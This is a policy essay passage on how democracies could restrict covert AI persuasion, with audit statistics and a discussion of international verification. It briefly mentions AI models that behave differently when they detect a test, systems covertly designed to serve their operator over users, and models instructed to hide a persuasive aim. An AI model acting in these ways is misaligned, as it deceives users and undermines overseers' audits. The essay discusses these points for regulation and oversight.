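The cost of training the leading models still keeps most organisations out, but following them is much cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) contrasts two figures from January 2025. The companies behind Stargate, an American infrastructure project, announced plans worth $500 billion, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly trained its R1 model for under $6 million. Neither figure is a good estimate of what one leading model costs. Stargate was to build data centres for many models and has spent more slowly than planned, and the DeepSeek figure left out earlier research and experiments. Dodge and Hochberg also say that Claude largely wrote this part of the article. The contrast illustrates the advantage of following, but it can't be used to calculate how large that advantage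 is.

For persuasion, the lag between closed and public models can be very short. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, extra training made Llama-3.1-8B about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Meta had published the Llama model about two weeks before OpenAI released that version. An organisation that wanted its own persuasive model therefore needed a training method, which the researchers have since described, rather than better public weights.

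The method is also affordable. Training the reward model used 56,283 conversations of about nine minutes each, or about 8,400 hours of participants' time. At an assumed $12 an hour, that would cost roughly $100,000, plus salaries and computing. According to a 2018 American indictment, the Russian organisation behind fake American social media accounts had a budget of over $1.25 million a month by September 2016, part of it for work aimed at Russians and other audiences. Paying the participants would have taken less than three days of that budget.

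Governments want tools for covert persuasion. The Russian organisation was paying people to write posts years before chatbots could write them, and GoLaxy's work in Taiwan and Hong Kong shows that such operations now use AI. This demand makes a ban on possession look hopeless, whether or not the operations succeed.

Control over access to audiences is much more concentrated than control over models. A group with a persuasive model on a laptop still has to reach people, usually through a social network, an app store or an advertising company. Filters on Reddit eventually hid the posts of most accounts in the Zurich experiment. A few large companies own the general assistants with hundreds of millions of users. A rule aimed at the delivery of covert persuasion would therefore cover fewer firms than one aimed at its production.

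### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that treaties on AI would weaken the countries that obey them. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They say that arms control works by counting and limiting weapons, but the same AI model can write a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help to design a protein, and an inspector who visited during each task would see no difference.

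They also expect compliance to be unequal. American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party could decide that its own companies needn't comply. Since China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, it would gain from slowing the United States. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They conclude that the United States should restrict its rivals' access to chips, software and skilled people while developing AI as fast as possible.

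The argument about inspection is convincing for a treaty that limits what models can do, and it agrees with Vaynman and Volpe's theory. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that the fear of cheating is reasonable. But almost all the examples used are failed agreements. Scharre and Lamberth count an agreement as useful if it reduces harm despite some violations, and by that standard the Chemical Weapons Convention has been very useful, even though Syria broke it.

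Dodge and Hochberg's alternative would do little about covert persuasion. Export controls on advanced chips can slow a country that wants to train the largest models, although Dodge and Hochberg describe people getting around the controls by smuggling servers and renting restricted chips through cloud services. The controls can't stop anyone from tuning a small model whose weights are already public. A faster American programme wouldn't protect a voter from a chatbot with a false identity either.

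Governments can also limit a use without controlling the technology. The CCW's rules on incendiary weapons restrict attacks in areas where civilians are concentrated, but armies keep the weapons and may use them against soldiers elsewhere. Watts cites incendiaries as a weapon that states refused to ban but agreed to regulate. Similarly, a law could forbid a campaign from presenting its chatbot as a local resident without limiting how capable the model is, how many chips its developer buys or what the armed forces do with it. Such a law wouldn't slow the United States in a race with China, so much of the case against AI arms control doesn't apply to it.

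Unequal compliance with a ban remains a problem when the persuader is a foreign government. Fear of retaliation helps to restrain armies in war, but it may do less to deter covert persuasion. A government that controls its own newspapers and internet has less to lose from hidden foreign messages than a country with open media, and a democracy may not want to answer in kind. A treaty that only democracies obeyed would restrain the governments that already face journalists, courts and opposition parties at home. Democracies could still adopt the rule in their own laws, because their citizens have reason to object to covert persuasion by their own government whatever other countries do.

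## How a restriction on covert persuasion could be written and checked

A democracy can restrict covert persuasion without waiting for a treaty, but its lawmakers first have to decide what to regulate. They could forbid certain uses of AI, certain effects on people or certain training objectives. They could also limit who gets persuasive models, or forbid operators to hide what they are doing.

### Five designs

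| The rule targets | Who must obey | Proof of a breach | Honest conduct it might forbid | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Campaigns, companies and agencies that run the system | Account records, contracts and instructions | Satire or undercover journalism | Practices that the law doesn't list |
| Effect | Whoever makes or runs the system | A randomised comparison of users | Good teaching or accurate health advice | Small, slow or scattered changes |
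| Training objective | Developers and anyone who tunes a model | Training code, reward data and internal messages | A tutor trained to correct pupils' mistakes | Persuasion that comes from written instructions |
| Access | Developers and hosting companies | Test scores and records of who received the model | Open use by charities and health services | Models that are already public |
| Non-disclosure | Whoever runs the system | Notices to users that don't match the instructions | Anonymous speech by dissidents | Influence that works despite disclosure |

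A rule about use might forbid a campaign from running chatbots that pose as local residents. Some companies already have such rules. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of covert AI agents in a discontinued field experiment, notes that OpenAI's usage policies restrict false online engagement and require operators to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system. These policies bind only OpenAI's customers, while a law would also apply to someone running a publicly available model on a laptop.

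A rule based on effects doesn't have to list prohibited practices, but the size of a change in opinion doesn't show whether the cause was manipulation or what Akbulut and colleagues call rational persuasion. Lawmakers can protect teachers and doctors from such a rule by requiring proof of significant harm, as the EU does. However, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that this requirement makes the EU's ban likely to miss AI output that is accurate but misleading.

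Rules about training objectives would apply earlier. CEPA, a Washington think tank, wants regulators, at a minimum, to stop AI systems from using people's reactions in real time to persuade them. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) proposes a similar ban. Both proposals target a feedback loop in which a system says something, reads the person's words, tone or expression, adjusts its next message and repeats. Smart glasses could let the system read eye movements and vital signs too.

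"Real time" is an odd criterion for the ban. A company could study each day's conversations overnight and improve the next day's messages without breaking the ban, but an AI tutor that noticed a pupil's confusion and tried another explanation might break it.

Limiting access requires deciding how persuasive an AI system can be before it is restricted. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by an international group of scientists, puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that they will not cross a red line, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. This is reasonable when the line is clear, but there is no agreed limit for persuasion.

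Disclosure rules are easier to follow. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes a red line under which AI systems must reveal that they aren't human. But the 2024 commentary in Diplomatic Courier points out that people copy chatbot text into emails, whose readers never see the original notice. *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues more broadly that transparency is an inadequate answer to systems that find and exploit weaknesses in one person's decision-making. This objection is convincing for a bare "AI-generated" label, but less so for disclosure of the chatbot's instructions, which halved the chatbot's effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

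Lawmakers can combine these designs. Hiding is the easiest element to prove from documents, so it is a sensible basis for the offence. Effect tests could help a regulator decide which systems to investigate and how large a fine to impose.

### An illustrative clause

A first draft might combine a training objective with non-disclosure:

> *Illustration, first draft:* No one may optimise an AI system to change people's beliefs while hiding that aim from them. This ban does not apply to therapy or research that those people have consented to.

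Suppose a public health agency tunes a chatbot on the replies that made people most willing to get vaccinated. The agency complies with the draft rule if it tells users that the service encourages vaccination, but breaks it if it calls the service neutral, even though everything the chatbot says is true. This seems fair, because the agency can comply by adding one sentence. But the draft covers only beliefs, so it wouldn't apply if the agency tuned appointment reminders to make patients anxious.

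The draft does worse with a campaign's undisclosed agent, and might leave one of the clearest cases of covert persuasion legal. A campaign could tell an ordinary commercial model to pose as a retired nurse and win votes for a candidate. Because the campaign hasn't trained anything, its lawyers can argue that it hasn't "optimised" a system. The model could even disclose that it is trying to win votes while still posing as a nurse, since the draft forbids hiding the aim but not the source.

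A foreign intelligence service that tunes a public model on its own servers clearly breaks the rule, but no court can make it pay a fine. Better wording can't solve that. It can, however, reach people inside the country who knowingly help, such as a marketing firm that rents out accounts. A revised clause could read:

> The revised illustrative rule reads: "No person or public body may train, instruct or operate an AI system to change people's beliefs, emotions or choices while hiding from them that it is an AI system or what it is meant to achieve. In advertising and election campaigns, hiding the sponsor is also a breach. So is knowingly helping someone else to do any of these things. The rule exempts therapy and independently approved research in which people have agreed in advance that some information may be withheld."

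The campaign now breaks the rule by instructing its agent to pose as a nurse, and the health agency has to be open about its reminders. A dissident can still hide her name when she isn't advertising or campaigning in an election. An online shop doesn't have to announce that its assistant is meant to sell clothes, because a reasonable customer already knows. If a campaign says its chatbot is "meant to inform" but has instructed it to win votes, an investigator can compare that statement with the instructions.

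Researchers could continue experiments like that of Fisher and colleagues, in which volunteers learned about the chatbot's slant only at the end, as long as the volunteers agreed beforehand that researchers might withhold information. The Reddit experiment would not qualify because its researchers never asked users for their consent.

The revised clause still would not cover a chatbot that has learned to flatter people without anyone intending it. Lawmakers could address this with a separate duty to test widely used systems and fix any problems the tests find.

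### Records, researchers and whistleblowers

An investigator would probably start with the operator's instructions and the developer's training records. If a company has trained a separate model to score possible replies, the investigator can give that model pairs of replies and see whether it scores the more persuasive one higher. These checks won't always be conclusive, because a system that gets higher scores for longer conversations may learn to influence people without any mention of persuasion in its training records.

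*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes a checklist that would produce useful evidence. It calls for organisations to log conversations where there is a risk of manipulation, define what separates legitimate influence from manipulation in their setting, and review users' complaints. But each organisation chooses its own definition, and a company that profits from influence has reason to choose a lenient one. A regulator could set minimum criteria and check compliance without reading everyone's messages by inspecting a sample of the logs with names removed.

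Conversation logs are less useful without the model's instructions. When Salvi and colleagues told models to hide their intent to sell certain books, the models changed their tactics and wording, which accounted for 90% of the drop in persuasion compared with models that didn't have to hide it. A covert seller's replies may therefore look more like ordinary advice, even though a line in its instructions states the aim.

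Companies could alter such records before an inspection. Experts at a 2025 meeting described in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) supported cryptographic commitments as a safeguard. For example, a company could calculate a short digital fingerprint of its instructions to the system and file it with the regulator before deployment. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the text, but changing even one word changes the fingerprint, so an inspector can later check that the company has handed over the original. The inspector still needs evidence that the system used those instructions.

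Outside researchers can test the version the public uses. They should use accounts that look ordinary, because a company could give known inspectors a cleaner version. The experts also mentioned AI models that behave differently when they detect a test. They discussed licensing independent organisations to certify models, with governments setting the standards. If developers could choose their own certifiers, they would have reason to pick undemanding ones.

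Incident reports from users are most useful against open pressure, such as a companion app guilt-tripping its users. Reports of hidden influence will mostly have to come from companies' own monitoring or from staff.

A single employee may be able to prove intent, which no test on users can do, by handing over a message in which a manager orders staff to hide a sponsor. The law should therefore let employees give confidential training records to the regulator and protect them from dismissal for doing so.

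### How many people an audit needs

A randomised test can show whether hidden instructions change opinions. Suppose a regulator suspects that a company has instructed its assistant to secretly favour one side in a referendum. The regulator orders the company to remove the suspected instruction for half of a random sample of users and leave the assistant unchanged for the other half, then later asks both groups how they would vote. The test exposes nobody to more persuasion than the company already does.

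The approximate number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the average level of support across the two groups and *d* is the difference to detect, both as fractions. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, which means there is about a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means there is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*.

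If the instruction raises support from 50% to 52%, *p* is 0.51 and *d* is 0.02:

*n* = 2 × 0.51 × 0.49 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

For a rise from 50% to 60%, *p* is 0.55, *d* is 0.10 and *n* is about 390. The larger test needs about 25 times as many people because the difference it is meant to detect is five times smaller, and the formula divides by the square of that difference.

An assistant with millions of users can easily supply 19,600 people for the two groups combined. A campaign's chatbot that talks with only 2,000 voters would have 1,000 people in each group, so the test could reliably detect only shifts of about 6 points or more.

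An operator could make covert persuasion harder to detect by applying the instruction to only one user in five. If the instruction moves those users by 10 points and doesn't affect the rest, the average shift is 2 points, and the regulator needs 9,800 people per group instead of 390. The regulator would need only 390 per group if it could identify the targeted users from the logs.

Personalisation can hide an assistant's effect on opinion from a test that compares averages. Suppose an assistant pleases people by strengthening whatever view they already hold. If half of them move 10 points towards the measure and half move 10 points away, the average doesn't change, and even a test with a million participants would miss the effect. The regulator would have to examine different kinds of users separately. With ten kinds, it should use a stricter significance level, such as 0.5%, because more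 comparisons produce more false alarms. Detecting a 10-point shift would then take about 660 people in each of the two test groups for each kind of user, or 13,200 in all.

To detect a slow effect, a regulator needs a long study or a very large sample. If an assistant moves opinion by 0.2 points a month, the total reaches 2 points after ten months. Detecting the change after one month would take about 980,000 people in each group, compared with about 9,800 after ten months. But participants drop out of long studies. If 40% leave before the end, the regulator has to start with about 16,300 people per group to finish with 9,800, and the people who leave may differ from those who stay.

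A regulator also needs to check a positive result before fining anyone. Suppose it tests 100 systems, ten of which shift opinion by the amount the test was designed to detect. The test will flag about eight of those ten and wrongly flag four or five of the other 90, so more than a third of the flagged systems will be false positives. Repeating the test on the flagged systems would clear nearly all the false positives but miss one or two more of the persuasive systems.

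Even a reliable result shows only that the instruction changed opinions. The regulator still has to prove from notices and records that the operator hid the instruction. A third group that can read the instruction would help measure how much of the effect depends on hiding it.

### What states can check of one another

A government can't order a foreign state to run such a test or hand over its records, but it can study online accounts that target its citizens, question local contractors and trace payments through domestic banks. To learn what instructions a foreign agency wrote, it would probably need a leak or a spy.

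Test-ban talks show why it is hard for rivals to agree on inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections would have offered reassurance, but they would also have given inspectors a chance to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

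Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that AI agreements could get caught in a loop. A government that fears espionage limits inspectors' access, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make espionage easier. Better analytical software can make this worse, because a rival may learn more from the same data.

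Daley's main example is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs. National laws would require laboratories and data centres to keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare those records with lists of chips. Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that inspectors can check compliance without learning unrelated secrets, and the inspected side can verify what the inspectors collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

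Large training runs are much easier to monitor than covert persuasion because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, while tuning a small persuasive model takes very little of either. Monitoring a foreign influence operation would also mean inspecting an intelligence service, where governments least want inspectors. A joint secretariat to monitor covert persuasion therefore seems unrealistic at present.

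Daley's point about political judgement applies to domestic audits too. Statistics can't determine whether a 2-point shift is the right one to look for. Opponents of a rule could insist that regulators be able to detect a 1-point shift, which would take about 39,000 people per group, and then call the rule unenforceable.

Without inspections, promises between governments are weak, though not worthless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains how a public pledge can "tie hands" because a government that breaks its word damages its reputation. The paper considers a more extreme case, in which the United States promises not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Public pledges seem even less suited to covert persuasion, because a government's reputation suffers only if someone exposes what it did. A later government may also have different aims from the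 one that made the pledge.

States could still test detection methods together. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, whose seismologists spent two decades developing ideas that negotiators later used in the system for verifying the 1996 nuclear test ban. For covert persuasion, scientists from several countries could plant harmless test accounts on a platform and measure how many each method found. They would have to work much faster than the seismologists did, but no government would have to open its secret services to inspection.

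### Proposed red lines on manipulation

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on enforceable international limits by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The campaign doesn't endorse specific prohibitions, but its website gives examples. One would forbid systems that deceive people into thinking they are talking with a human, and another, systems that enable hidden or manipulative interactions with children. Like the revised clause, both depend partly on what people don't know.

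Another example, "large-scale superhuman persuasion", is harder to apply. It covers systems that persuade better than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations. By 2026, AI models had beaten expert debaters in text conversations, so the rule would depend almost entirely on the word "manipulate", which the example doesn't define.

The experts at The Future Society's meeting discussed a stricter version, under which developers could not publicly release a system able to shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of users. Because the ability alone would trigger the ban, it could also block a model that a health service wanted to use openly. The experts associated this ability with psychological profiling, although personalisation added little to persuasiveness in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

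The meeting's idea of "secret loyalty", covertly designing a system to serve its provider or operator instead of its users, is more useful. An inspector can look for evidence of this in contracts and instructions without setting a limit on persuasiveness. Making concealment the offence also avoids much of a problem that several of the experts raised. They feared that industry's demands for "quantifiable evidence" would leave some harms unaddressed, because psychological effects are often delayed and vary between people.

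The Global Call says a treaty should contain a list of prohibitions, ways to audit compliance and an independent body to oversee it. It suggests a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency can visit known nuclear sites and account for nuclear material, but covert persuasion has no comparable material or list of sites.

Governments are also far from agreeing on a common authority. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, while the United States opposed a global regulatory body (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop within a year a framework for AI risks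 (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The next day a UN committee approved a draft that would only affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. Even that draft passed by only 79 votes to 57, over American and EU objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026).

The Future Society's experts expected governments to avoid binding international limits for now. They preferred model laws that countries could adapt, conditions on government purchases, and closer coordination of existing consumer and data-protection law. These measures would suit disclosure rules well. For example, a government could refuse to buy an assistant whose developer won't let auditors see its instructions.

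### When to tighten or lift the rule

Different parts of the law should last for different periods. The duties to keep logs and run large tests could expire after three years unless the legislature renews them, because both are expensive and logs can endanger users' privacy. The ban on covert persuasion could have no expiry date, since an honest operator can comply cheaply. The regulator could publish a review every two years and after each national election.

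Legislators should decide in advance what evidence would justify changing the rule. They might tighten it if two independent tests found that hidden instructions moved opinion by at least 2 points, or if investigators kept finding that operators complied with notices too vague to inform anyone. They might add testing duties for companion apps if year-long studies showed lasting changes in users' emotional lives.

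A statistically non-significant result is not enough evidence to loosen the rule. If a test with 390 people per group finds no difference, the margin of error is still about 7 percentage points either way, so the test can't rule out a fairly large effect. With 9,800 people per group, the margin is about 1.4 points. Several tests of that size, including some that lasted for months, would be a reasonable basis for dropping the costly duties. Lawmakers might still keep the ban on false identities, as broadcasters kept their rules on subliminal messages.

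The power to change the rule also needs limits, because a government could use it against its critics. The regulator could suspend a duty that proved useless, but extending the ban would require a vote in the legislature. Daley recommends basing new demands for access on tested evidence, and the same condition would suit a regulator that wants to read more of people's conversations.
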